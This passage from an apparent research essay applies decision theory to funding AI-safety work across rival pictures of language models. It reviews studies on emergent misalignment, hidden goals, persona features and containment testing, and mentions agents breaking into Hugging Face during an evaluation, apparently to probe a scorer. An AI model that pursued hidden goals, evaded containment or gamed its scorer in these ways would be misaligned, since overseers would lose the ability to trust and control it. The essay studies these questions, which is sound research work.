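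The evidence for three of the four candidate interventions has gaps. For inoculation and for good examples in pre-training, the detailed evidence comes mostly from models trained to imitate text or trained on comparisons of answers. The best-supported probes are for traits that people have. The Center on Long-Term Risk, whose researchers worked on inoculation, thinks the Assistant is roughly a recombination of existing personas, but adds in a footnote that this is more likely after training to follow instructions than after reinforcement learning on checked answers. Goals outside the characters seem most likely to arise from that kind of reinforcement learning, so there is least evidence about the case that would matter most to someone who takes the agent picture seriously.

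A record of stopping ordinary mistakes would be evidence that containment is useful under the pattern-matching picture, but it would not show that containment can stop a system that is looking for a way out. To test that, developers need people or models to attack the restrictions deliberately.

Researchers could estimate some of the missing numbers by building models for which another picture is true by design. They might train a small network to pursue a goal by reinforcement learning alone, with no documents describing a character who has that goal, and then test whether inoculation or a probe makes any difference. The result would carry over only if the artificial goal resembled one that arises without being deliberately trained in. Tests of lie detectors on models trained to lie have the same limitation.

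A funder who maximises expected payoff doesn't have to lower an estimate just because it is a guess, as long as it is as likely to be too low as too high. But whether an intervention is acceptable under every picture depends on its lowest payoff, which is often the estimate with the least evidence behind it. She should be even more suspicious of a group of such interventions if researchers tested them all on the same assumption, since they could all fail if that assumption is wrong.

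### If the first dangerous systems are not language models

All three pictures describe a network that begins by learning to predict text. The first systems able to do great harm might develop differently, for example by learning to pursue goals before they learn much about the world, or by acquiring most of their abilities after release. The Center on Long-Term Risk admits that studying personas is "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. Its defense is that it isn't sure what else researchers could study by experiment now that would be much more likely to apply to those systems.

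The essay also lists ways the bet could fail. A perfectly rational system's behaviour would follow from its goals, its beliefs and how it makes decisions, so character would play no part. Enough training might produce certain traits in any system because they are useful for almost any goal. Or advanced systems might have personas too alien for human intuition. Raymond Douglas, in a comment the essay quotes, thinks some lessons would still apply to a perfectly rational system. No real system can work out every consequence of its actions, so it would have to rely on stored habits, which might resemble personas.

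The four interventions would not carry over equally well to a different kind of system. Inoculation requires a system that learns from examples with instructions attached and understands what the instructions imply. Providing good examples of AI behaviour requires a stage of training in which the system reads. An auditor could probably still compare a new system's internal activity in different situations, but might no longer have a library of human text that displays the traits she is looking for. Containment carries over best because it limits what the system can reach, although people must still recognise harmful actions. Experimental methods may also remain useful after language models are replaced. For example, any system that learns from examples will be worth checking for bad behaviour that returns when a test resembles the training.

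A funder can include in her calculation the probability t that the first dangerous systems are not language models. Suppose that in this case character work achieves nothing, while containment keeps its full value. With constant returns, character work is worth 6.4(1 − t) and containment 5.3, so containment is the better use of the budget once t is above about 17%. This threshold is low, given that experts disagree about whether the first dangerous systems will be language models.

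Character work would probably still have some value if other systems replaced language models. Language models may help to build, test and monitor their successors, and developers will want them to be honest about how well that work is going. If character work keeps half its value this way, the threshold rises to about 34%. Reliable language models would also help people build the new systems faster, which could offset some of that benefit.

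## The value of an experiment before it is run

So far the funder has divided her budget using the credences she started with. She could instead spend part of it on an experiment that helps tell the pictures apart, and divide the rest once she has the result. The experiment takes money from character work, the search for hidden goals and containment, so she has to judge what its result is worth before she runs it.

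### What perfect knowledge would be worth

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out the standard method for business decisions. For each possible result of the experiment, the decision maker finds the best act. She then averages what those acts would achieve, weighting each result by its present probability. The experiment is worth the difference between this average and what she would expect to achieve by choosing now. Its cost and benefit must be measured on the same scale, which can be money or something else, such as patients cured or hours of research, both of which Raiffa and Schlaifer mention.

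No experiment can be worth more than one that reveals the true state of the world for certain. If V(a, s) is the payoff of act a in state s, this upper limit, the expected value of perfect information, is

Σ P(s) · maxₐ V(a, s) − maxₐ Σ P(s) · V(a, s).

The funder chooses after learning the state in the first term and before learning it in the second. With constant returns, a funder who knew the right picture would put everything into the line that does best under it, and would achieve 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.0 on average. Without that knowledge she puts everything into character work and achieves 6.4, so perfect knowledge is worth 2.6. This is also the expected regret of character work, 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 1. Raiffa and Schlaifer show that the two quantities are always equal.

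In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard imagined buying the answer to a question from a clairvoyant (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). A real study is worth no more than the clairvoyant's answer, so nobody should pay more for it. The funder's limit is 29% of her budget, because with the answer in hand the remaining 71% would achieve 0.71 × 9.0, or about 6.4, which is what she can achieve without buying it.

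Howard also showed that the value of information depends on what one can do with it as well as on how uncertain one is. In his example, a company bids for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its competitors' lowest bid anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add 1/96 to this, while learning the lowest competing bid would add 27/96, although the second range is only twice as wide as the first. A company that knows the lowest competing bid can decide whether to win the contract, whereas knowing its own cost only helps it choose how much to bid.

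The same thing happens in the funder's table. A perfect answer to the question "Is the agent picture right?" is worth 2.4 to her, because if the answer is yes, she will move the whole budget to hidden goals, where it achieves 10 instead of 2. A perfect answer to "Is the pattern-matching picture right?" is worth only 0.2, because if the answer is yes, she will move the budget to containment, which achieves 5, from character work, which would have achieved 4. She is nearly as unsure about the second question as about the first, but answering it would improve her allocation much less.

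### Two imperfect tests

Real experiments leave some doubt. If z is a result, the expected value of an experiment's information is

Σ P(z) · maxₐ Σ P(s | z) · V(a, s) − maxₐ Σ P(s) · V(a, s).

Take a test for goals that belong to no character. It comes out positive 80% of the time if the agent picture is right and 20% of the time otherwise. With constant returns, the funder can expect the following:

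| Result | Probability | Credence in agent picture afterwards | Best use of the budget | Expected payoff | Payoff of character work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38% | 63% | Hidden goals | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| Negative | 62% | 10% | Character work | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Averaged over the two results, she achieves 7.5, so the test is worth 1.1. All of that value comes from the positive result. A negative result makes her more confident in character work, but she would have funded that anyway, and Raiffa and Schlaifer assign zero value to any result that leaves the choice unchanged.

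*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected gain in utility from the buying price, which is the most one should pay. The gain here is 1.1. The buying price is about 15% of the budget, because the remaining 85% would achieve 0.85 × 7.5, or about 6.4, the same as the full budget without the experiment.

A second test comes out positive 55% of the time if the agent picture is true and 45% of the time otherwise. A positive result raises her credence in the agent picture from 30% to only 34%. Work on hidden goals becomes the better use of the money only at about 42%, so she would fund character work whatever the result, and the test has no value to her even if it is free. A test that is equally accurate whether or not the agent picture is true would have to be right more than 63% of the time to be useful to her. A study can therefore provide a little evidence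 about what language models are, and interest researchers for good reasons, without having any value for this decision.

### Good's theorem

The weak test does not change the expected payoff of the decision. More generally, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers that payoff, and that it raises it if there is any chance that the result will change the choice. Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and traces the idea to a manuscript that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

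The proof compares two orders of the same operations. Let g(z, a) be the payoff of act a when the result is z, weighted by the probability of that result. Someone who looks first picks the best act for each result and adds up the payoffs. Someone who doesn't look has to pick one act for all results. Since

Σ maxₐ g(z, a) ≥ maxₐ Σ g(z, a),

where the sums run over the results z, looking first can't do worse. She could always ignore the result and do what she would have done without it.

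Skyrms makes the proof's assumptions explicit. Besides being free, the experiment must not change the state of the world or the available acts. His example of one that does comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, when it is needed, says he knows it is dry because he lit it earlier to make sure. The decision maker must also expect to revise her credences correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence but picks the worst option.

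An experiment on a copy of a language model usually meets the condition that it not change the state of the world. Publishing the result may still change that state. Later networks can be trained on the result and may behave differently because of it. Companies also read the results, and if evidence for the persona picture led them to drop their containment, the experiment would have changed the situation the funder was trying to learn about.

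An experiment rarely makes any claim about a network certain, but the result still applies. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to evidence that only shifts a person's credences.

The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them. Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem to show this. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a clear box containing $1,000. She then offers you a free look inside the opaque box. Whatever you see, you will take both boxes, because you will know what the opaque box holds and taking both will get you $1,000 more. Taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so an evidential decision theorist would refuse to look. Ahmed and Salow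 argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false for other reasons too, and that the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking is rational only when it is a way of doing that. A research funder is not dealing with a predictor, so the failure in Newcomb's problem need not worry her, but the advice is still useful to her.

The value of evidence differs greatly between the rules that need no credences. Under maximin, even perfect knowledge of the right picture has no value, because containment already guarantees 5 and no option achieves more than 5 under the pattern-matching picture. Under minimax regret, the test that is right 80% of the time is very valuable. If the funder plans to put everything into hidden goals after a positive result and everything into character work after a negative one, her expected regret is at most 1.6 under any picture,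 compared with 3.73 for her best choice without the test.

### Why diversifying makes experiments less valuable

Assuming constant returns makes the experiment look more valuable, because the funder then bets her whole budget on one picture of what language models are. With square-root returns, she puts 45% of her budget into character work, 24% into hidden goals and 31% into containment, for an expected return of 9.55. The best split changes to 18%, 51% and 31% after a positive result from the better test, and to 62%, 11% and 27% after a negative one. Her average return with the test is 9.88, so the test is worth 0.34.

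| | Constant returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff without information | 6.4 | 9.55 |
| Value of perfect knowledge | 2.6 | 1.09 |
| Value of the 80/20 test | 1.1 | 0.34 |
| Most she should pay for the 80/20 test | 15% of the budget | just under 7% |
| Value of the 55/45 test | 0 | 0.009 |

The test adds only 3.5% to what she would achieve without it, yet she can spend nearly 7% of the budget on it before it stops being worthwhile. This is because returns diminish, so giving up the last few percent of the budget reduces what she achieves by a smaller percentage. The weak test is now worth something, because even a small change in her credences slightly alters the best split, but it is worth only about 0.2% of the budget.

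Diversifying and experimenting are partly substitutes, because both protect the funder against having funded the wrong work. Once she has money in every line of research, she has less to gain from learning which one she should have chosen. Perfect knowledge would still add about 11% to her expected payoff, because whichever picture of language models is correct, some of her money is going to work that achieves little.

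Experiments are therefore worth most to funders who cannot spread their money. Take the earlier case in which a line needs at least 40% of the budget to achieve anything, so the funder can support only two. Without a test she can expect 8.31, and the test adds 0.85, two and a half times what it adds for a funder who can support all three lines. She may be unable to afford it, since funders often can't support three lines because their budgets are small. But once someone publishes a result, every funder can use it. Suppose two funders with equal budgets are dividing money between the same lines of work, and a test costs 10% of one budget. Neither should pay for it alone, because it is worth only 7% of a budget to each of them, but both gain if they split the cost and pay 5% each.

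### Late results, expired findings and institutions that would not move

These figures hold only if the result arrives before the funder spends anything, it applies to the models she cares about, and she acts on it. In practice, any of these conditions can fail.

A late result can affect only how the remaining money is spent. With constant returns, a result that comes halfway through the budget is worth half as much as one that comes at the start, or 0.55. A grant that pays a research group's salaries for three years commits the money on the first day, so there may be none left to redirect when a result comes in the second year.

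Findings also expire. The test tells her about the models that exist when she runs it, while the budget is meant to make later models safe, and developers may have changed how they train them. Suppose there is a probability k that the result still applies to those later models. If it doesn't, her original credences are the right ones for them, and moving everything to hidden goals is a mistake that costs 6.4 − 4.7 = 1.7. A positive result, which leads her to make that move, comes up 38% of the time. The test is therefore worth

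1.1k − 0.38 × 1.7 × (1 − k).

The value is 0.75 when k is 80% and 0.23 when k is 50%. Below about 37%, she should ignore the result and so should not pay for the test. The value falls faster than k because a finding that no longer holds does harm if she keeps trusting it.

A finding about a kind of training should stay useful longer than a finding about one model. "This model has no goals outside its character" may be out of date within months. "Training that rewards only results produces such goals" remains useful for as long as developers use that kind of training, and they can also use it to decide what to avoid. Irving, who called for evidence about whether alignment is an adversarial problem, lists questions of this second type in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, including which kinds of training make a capable system's alignment robust and which make it fragile. He thinks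 the questions may not yet be sharp enough for one answer to settle the matter, and that sharpening them is valuable in itself. A study that compares several kinds of training usually costs more than a test of one finished model, so the funder has to weigh how much longer the finding will stay useful against the extra cost.

The compulsive loser breaks the third assumption, and institutions can break it too, though usually less dramatically. A laboratory may have hired forty people for character work, told the public about it and built its training around it. If the laboratory has only a 50% chance of changing its plans after a positive result, the test is worth at most half as much to it. If it would accept only results that support its existing work, the test is worth nothing, because a negative result would not change its plans anyway.

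These losses multiply. With an 80% chance that the finding still applies, half the budget already spent and a 50% chance that anyone acts on it, the value falls from 1.1 to 0.19. The test is then worth less than 3% of the budget.

Funders can easily check for the last problem by writing down, before they pay for a study, how they would divide the money after each possible result. If the division is the same for every result, they should not run the study for the sake of this decision. Otherwise, they have a record to compare with what they do later.

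The example can also understate a result's value, because it allows only three responses. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* points out that, even if every research bet failed, evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard would matter for policy, deployment decisions and estimates of how much time the field needs. A result that might persuade a government to delay a dangerous system could be worth far more than one that only changes how grants are allocated.

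### Staged commitment and reserves

The funder can recover some of the lost value by making her decisions in stages. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a sequential analysis that works out whether a second experiment would be worth running after each possible result of the first. For the 80/20 test with constant returns, a second test is worthless after a negative result, because even a positive one would only return her to her original credences, under which she funds character work anyway. After a positive result, a second test is worth 0.72, because it has a 42% chance of coming out negative and saving her from a move to hidden goals that would lose her 1.7. She should therefore pay for one test and buy the second only if the first is positive. This assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes, since a second run of the same flawed method would add little.

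She can stage the research grants in the same way, by funding each group for a year and making the next year's money depend on results she names in advance. But short grants may put off good researchers who want a lasting job, and some projects take more than a year to produce anything.

Otherwise, she can hold some money back. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* present Good's theorem as advice to put off a final decision if you can first see free evidence that might change it. In AI safety, waiting usually makes the money less effective, because money spent this year may train people who are productive next year, and work that arrives after a dangerous system has been released comes too late to prevent harm. With constant returns and a free test, the funder should hold back the whole budget if waiting reduces what the money achieves by less than 15%, and spend it immediately if the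 reduction is larger.

With square-root returns, she can spend part of the budget straight away, in the proportions she would have used without the test, and use the rest to correct the split when the result comes in. The test is worth 0.34 if she holds back the whole budget, 0.33 if she holds back half, and 0.24 if she holds back a quarter. A modest reserve preserves most of the value because the best split after either result still includes much of what she has already funded. But she has to be able to spend the reserve quickly on whichever line the result favours. If the field has only a few people who can search for hidden goals, money that arrives late in the year will achieve less than the curve predicts.

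### Information as a by-product of direct work

Someone might object that the funder needs no separate experiments, because she can learn what she wants to know from work on interventions. A team that tries to improve the Assistant's character reduces risk while finding out whether the improvement holds. It also learns how well the intervention works, which the funder needs to know for her table and would not learn from a test of the pictures.

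The objection is sound if the by-product is as informative as the dedicated test. Suppose she spends the first quarter of the budget on character work, which also gives her the equivalent of the 80/20 result at no extra cost. With constant returns, she can redirect the other three quarters, for a gain of 0.83. A dedicated test that costs a tenth of the budget leaves her with 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, a gain of only 0.35.

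Ordinary success at an intervention will usually be less informative than the dedicated test. Good examples in the training text could improve a model's test results under any of the pictures. If the chance of apparent success is 90% under the persona and pattern-matching pictures and 80% under the agent picture, failure would raise her credence in the agent picture to 46%, just enough to change her choice, but it would happen only 13% of the time. The information is worth 0.07 if she has it before she spends anything, and 0.05 if it costs her the first quarter of the budget. On these numbers, the dedicated test is a much better source of information, even after subtracting its cost.

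A line of research also produces by-products only if someone funds it. If a funder spends her whole budget on character work, she learns little about whether a search for hidden goals would have found anything. This is a reason to keep a small project going in each line, even where constant returns would otherwise justify dropping it.

A team can often make its direct work more informative at little extra cost by adding a condition where the pictures predict different outcomes. For example, a group testing a new way to train the Assistant's character has already paid for the models and staff. It could train one more copy with a stronger reward for results and check whether the character persists. The funder then has to weigh the value of the answer against only the cost of the extra copy.

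## What experiments so far say about the rival pictures

Researchers ran most of the existing experiments to explain a surprising behaviour or to find out how a model works inside, not to tell the pictures apart. People applied the results to this debate later. A result should change a funder's credences only to the extent that it was more likely under one picture than under another. Hardly anyone wrote down those likelihoods in advance, so funders have to judge them after seeing the result.

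### Instructions that go against the training text

The strict form of the pattern-matching picture is the easiest to test because it makes a definite claim about what models cannot do. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) define it as the view that surface syntax and statistics about which symbols occur together can explain all of a model's output. They described invented languages in plain English, without showing any text in those languages, and chose rules that would make correct answers look very unlike ordinary writing. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen with and without written reasoning, OLMo, and a Llama base model, collecting 50 outputs from each for every rule.

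One set of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In the first condition, the models wrote an ordinary story. In the second, the prompt listed the rare pairs, but the models were still told to write a story in ordinary English. In the third, the prompt described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the models were told to write a story in it. A model that only echoes its prompt should use the pairs about equally often in the second and third conditions. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare pairs was 0% in the first condition, 0.2% in the second and 57% in the third. The Llama base model used slightly more of them in the third condition than in the second, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

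Another rule required the models to put an irrelevant verb ending in "-qw" beside each main verb. When the instructions added that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model's pairs became less similar. Neighbouring verbs in ordinary text usually have related meanings, so the models were going against a strong pattern in their training data.

The hardest tasks required translation under about 15 rules at once. For example, an ending that marked the past tense in one language marked the future in the other, so a model that copied the endings would get the tenses wrong. Qwen with written reasoning sometimes matched the answer key exactly. In a version where the answer could share no characters with the prompt, its answers had a median similarity to the key of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched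 eight training corpora for 19 strings from the tasks and found no sign that the models had seen these languages.

Under the strict view, an exact translation is very unlikely. Suppose that, of the funder's 20% credence in the pattern-matching picture, 5 points go to the strict view and 15 to the narrower claim that models are brittle and lack grounding. If the results were fifty times less likely under the strict view than under everything else, her credence in it would fall to about 0.1%, but her credence in the pattern-matching picture as a whole would fall only to 16%. The narrower claim remains plausible because it also implies that performance will drop as the symbols become less familiar, which it did. The study doesn't help distinguish the persona picture from the agent picture, since a network could follow unfamiliar instructions under either.

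The experiment has some weaknesses even as a test of the strict view. The prompts in the second and third conditions differed in more than the role of the letter pairs, and a copying error made the second condition's prompts less varied than planned. The evidence is also weakest for Llama, the system closest to a pure text predictor, so the strict view might fit base models better than assistants. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failure on the hardest translation may not generalize to current models. Bender and colleagues' original claim was about access to meaning, and Zimmerman and colleagues say they have not shown human-like understanding.

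### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for the persona picture is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code. Marks and colleagues group it with similar cases, such as a model trained to use archaic bird names that also said the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In both cases, the training examples and the later behaviour have little in common except the kind of person who might produce them.

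The most useful comparison comes from inoculation prompting, where asking for insecure code in the training prompts prevented the broad misalignment. If insecure code were simply associated with hostile text, the request should have made no difference. However, a pattern matcher that ties the code to the request would give the same result, so the comparison counts mainly against the cruder version of the pattern-matching picture.

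*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a survey of experts, conducted before the emergent misalignment result was published, showed that it was highly unexpected. The main ideas of the persona picture had been circulating since 2022, so people could know them and still not predict the result. The persona picture explains the result well now, but it deserves less credit than if its defenders had predicted it.

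Some questions also bring out far more of the misalignment than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict this variation from models' internal activity before the narrow training. Using activity recorded while a model read only the test questions, they could predict how aligned its answers would be after the training, for both the base model and the original assistant. They also varied the training schedule, but did not find one under which the model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed clearly better aligned. These results suggest that narrow training draws on something already in the network, which is evidence against the view that it builds goals from nothing. But what it draws on could be a set of characters or a set of associations between kinds of text, so the results do not favour the persona picture over pattern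 matching.

An experiment that Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 is harder to explain with the pattern-matching picture. They trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of it doing so. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it replied in German. Descriptions of a character had changed how the network played that character, as one would expect from the persona picture.

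### Characters inside the network

Researchers can also look for characters in a network's internal activity. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the text that activates it.

Wang and colleagues used this method in 2025 to find the feature in GPT-4o that links emergent misalignment to quotations from morally dubious characters. Of the several features that had become more active in the misaligned versions, this one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Chen and colleagues did something similar for traits such as sycophancy and evil, and found that the same internal directions were involved whether a prompt or further training had brought out the trait. They could break down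 the direction for "evil" into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

The persona picture predicts that a model will misbehave by using its representations of badly behaved people. The agent picture allows this too, since a network with its own goals would still need those representations to portray the Assistant. If the persona picture is right, suppressing those representations removes the source of the misbehaviour, but if the network has a hidden goal, suppressing them may change only its outward behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured outward behaviour, which would improve in either case. A pattern matcher might have a feature for hostile language without representing any person. The result perhaps favours the persona picture over the agent picture by two to one, and over the pattern-matching picture by less.

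Lu and colleagues found that a model's personas differ most along a direction called the Assistant Axis, which tracks how Assistant-like a speaker is. The Assistant sits at one end, close to helpful human professionals. When the experimenters pushed a model's activity towards the other end, it seemed to stop identifying as an AI assistant. Emotional conversations could also move a model away from the Assistant's end, and its behaviour changed with it. The axis already exists in base models, so post-training did not build the Assistant from nothing. But this hardly helps to choose between the persona and agent pictures, because the shoggoth's mask would also be made from whatever the network had learned in pre-training.

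The search for features that exist only after post-training seems more relevant to the agent picture. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that such features made up less than 1% of the total in the model they studied. Marks and colleagues say these features often relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that divide a dialogue into turns. The small number of such features seems to support the persona picture.

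The finding that only 1% of features are new may reflect a streetlight effect, Marks and colleagues' name for the risk that researchers mostly find the features that are easiest to interpret. Suppose a method detects 90% of the features carried over from pre-training but only 10% of the new ones. If 1% of the features it finds are new, the actual share is about 8%. A count also doesn't measure importance, because a handful of new features could represent a goal that influences everything else. The 1% figure should therefore change the funder's credences very little.

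### The Assistant's preferences in someone else's text

If the network has no preferences of its own, the Assistant's preferences should show up only when the Assistant is speaking. In the coin-flip test, Marks and colleagues looked for them in text that was supposed to be the user's. They paired each of five tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes with each of five that it dislikes. They wrote each pair twice, once with the preferred task assigned to heads and once to tails, which gave 50 inputs. The model then predicted how the user's account of the toss would continue.

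A pure text predictor should produce a roughly even split, as the base model did. The finished assistant favoured its preferred tasks across many of the inputs, which is strong evidence against the strict operating system view. In the case where it chose the preferred side 88% of the time, the disliked task was to help poison a city's water supply, so the model may also have been avoiding text that leads towards harm.

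Marks and colleagues gave the model the heading and first step of a set of instructions for making anthrax, without any dialogue formatting. The model changed the subject every time. Since no assistant was speaking, this too suggests that post-training can affect the network's output outside the Assistant's turns.

Neither result shows whether the network has acquired the Assistant's preferences, those preferences have only leaked into other text, or the network has learned to expect stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. The funder should move credence from the strict version of the persona picture to looser ones, but has little reason to move it to the agent picture.

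### How far a model will go in character

A related approach is to assign a model a different character and see what remains of its usual behaviour. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ANIMASK* with 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts. They stopped each story a little over halfway through and had each of six language models play the characters from there. They then had each model make the characters' important decisions again without the persona, keeping only the character's name, location and factual memories.

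A separate model graded how forcefully each character acted on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose and cross a line. Without seeing what the character had done, it also judged which steps the persona supported. The main analysis covers 2,824 of the 3,846 decisions, those made by characters who still showed their assigned personality when interviewed during the story.

In about three-quarters of these decisions, the model's action without the persona was already within the range the persona supported. The persona demonstrably changed how forceful the action was in only 7% of decisions for Gemini and 16% to 18% for the other five models. When a persona called for crossing a line, such as by threats or deception, the character did something milder a fifth of the time, compared with at most 3% of the time when it called for one of the three mildest steps. Only seven of the 240 replays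 ended with a character achieving a goal, while the human authors resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 stories.

The characters could still describe themselves accurately. In one story, a woman called Isolde puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this at every interview and got full marks for staying in character. But when her persona called for force at one decision, she chose a more cautious option, as the model did without the persona.

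Isolde was less ruthless than her description, though a simulator that could play any character equally well should have matched it. The results count against the idea that a prompt fully determines which character a network plays. Zhang and colleagues attribute the behavior that the prompt does not explain to the model, which could mean either the bare network or the Assistant. The study compared Isolde with a finished assistant acting without a persona, so her caution might belong to the Assistant and show through the role. It did not include a base model, which could have shown whether post-training produced the caution, though not whether the caution belongs to the Assistant or the network.

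The three-quarters figure may also overstate how much comes from the model. When the experimenters removed the persona, they kept the story so far, including the character's earlier actions. A good predictor can infer a character from that history. When GPT-5.5 played whole stories without personas, its answers in interviews initially resembled the missing persona. The shared tendency towards unresolved endings might have another cause, because the same model decided the consequences of actions in every replay.

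*ANIMASK* gives the funder little reason to change her credences in the persona and agent pictures. It gives her more reason to doubt tests that use a model's description of its character to predict how it will act. In 546 combinations of character and model, the correlation between how well a character described its traits and how often its persona changed its choices ranged from −0.22 to 0.09 across models.

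### One character among many

In the early simulators framework, the Assistant is one character among many, and the network has no special connection to it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested this by measuring how confidently models predict what comes next in a text. They collected five models' answers to the same 20 prompts and ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on all of them. Its predictions were clearly more confident on its own answers than on the others'. When they tested all five models this way, each predicted its own text most confidently. The Llama base model showed no such gap on the same answers.

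They also looked at what a model has settled on before it starts to answer. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, a post-trained model repeatedly chose the same few foods, while the base model's choices were more varied. In another test, they let the model answer freely, then replaced its stored representation of the question with that of a question about one particular food, such as haggis. The model then reported that someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They got this effect at least once for each of the eight topics they tried.

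Shanahan and colleagues said that a chatbot playing twenty questions never settles on an object. G. and Lindsey's evidence suggests that a post-trained model can settle on a topic, such as a food, before it writes the first word, and can later compare its answer with that choice. However, choosing a food in advance falls far short of having a lasting goal. G. and Lindsey interpret their results as evidence of a shift from simulating the Assistant towards being it.

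*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* extends the comparison to other characters played by the same Llama model. Each of 22 characters, from a librarian to a dragon, wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. The model then read the summaries, both in each role and as the ordinary Assistant, and said whether it had written them. As the Assistant, it put the probability that it had written the librarian's summaries at 89%, and the pirate's at 5%.

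The more distinctive characters seemed to judge a text by comparison with the Assistant. For example, the best predictor of whether the pirate would claim a summary was how much surer the model was of the text as the pirate than as the Assistant. When the study tried 22 other characters as the reference point, the Assistant was still among the three best for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.

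If the Assistant were simply a character run by a simulator, we might expect it to use the base model as its reference point. But for the characters most like the Assistant, the base model ranked only between 11th and 19th. The study therefore counts against the simulators framework, in which all characters have the same standing. However, the evidence is a set of correlations in one model, and a critic of the framework derived the prediction from it.

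Marks and colleagues' version of the persona picture already treats the Assistant as special, so it predicts these results better than the early framework does. The results also fit Kokotajlo's view that the distinction between the Assistant and the network breaks down with training. If the two merge completely, there may be no goals outside the character to look for, and researchers would need to ask whether the merged system's goals are good. A model's ability to recognise its own text is weak evidence either way about whether it has goals that conflict with the Assistant's.

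### Explanations after the fact

Marks and colleagues conclude that the coin-flip test, the anthrax instructions and the features that appear only after post-training give little evidence for choosing between the shoggoth view and its rivals. Each view can explain the results afterwards, and nobody had to commit to a prediction before seeing them.

The same problem affects the funder's calculation, because her conclusion depends on whose hindsight she accepts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before anyone had seen emergent misalignment, the probability of such a result was 30% under the persona picture, 10% under the agent picture and 5% under the pattern-matching picture. If she starts with credences of 50%, 30% and 20%, she should move to 79%, 16% and 5%. If she instead uses the explanation that persona theorists give now and raises their 30% to 90%, her credence in their picture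 rises to 92%. If she lets the defenders of all three pictures revise their numbers to 90%, her credences don't change.

Apparent failures of the persona picture can also be explained away. Language models sometimes rank 9.11 above 9.9, or give contradictory answers about whether 3 + 5 is 8, which people rarely do. Marks and colleagues point out that an author may write a character who says water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know better. In the same way, a network may get facts wrong while portraying a knowledgeable assistant. They think an error would count against the persona picture only if the author put it there for some purpose other than portraying the character. This is reasonable for arithmetic mistakes, but if every inhuman act can count as a poor portrayal by the network, the persona picture rules out little.

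Some evidence for the persona picture also comes from an experiment that led the model toward its answer. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. They think that nothing in its post-training would have encouraged that goal and that it came from stories about AI. That seems right, but the experimenters had already supplied the idea of a secret goal, and the model only had to say what the goal was. G. and Lindsey's work gives another reason for caution, since models respond differently to their own words than to words someone else has written for them.

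Real incidents are even harder to interpret than experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked, though there was no control group. That motive would fit a network that wants high scores, an Assistant that takes tests too seriously, or a habit that was rewarded in training.

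### Predictions that can fail

In his 1964 article "Strong Inference", the physicist John Platt proposed that scientists address such debates by stating several rival hypotheses, running an experiment in which every possible result would rule out at least one of them, and repeating the process with the hypotheses that remain. He recommended asking what experiment could disprove a given hypothesis, and what hypothesis a given experiment could disprove. He thought some fields, such as molecular biology, advanced unusually fast because their researchers routinely worked this way.

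The coin-flip test partly meets his standard. It could have ruled out the view that a post-trained network is only a text predictor, and it more or less did. But no result would have ruled out the shoggoth view, because a network might have goals that don't affect what it writes about coins.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo proposes a related standard in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), that evidence supports a claim only if it comes from a test that would probably have revealed a flaw in the claim had there been one. The Assistant Axis fits the persona picture, but a shoggoth playing the Assistant would probably have produced a similar axis, so finding one was not a severe test of that picture. Suppressing the toxic persona feature would be a more severe test if researchers then checked for misbehaviour in situations where a hidden goal should still have an effect.

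Platt's method is harder to apply to pictures than to precise hypotheses. Each picture may be partly true, and every experiment relies on further assumptions, such as that a feature's label is accurate. A defender can always blame a bad result on one of those assumptions. To prevent this, each picture's defenders should write down before the test which version they are defending, how probable they think each result is, and what would show that the test itself had failed.

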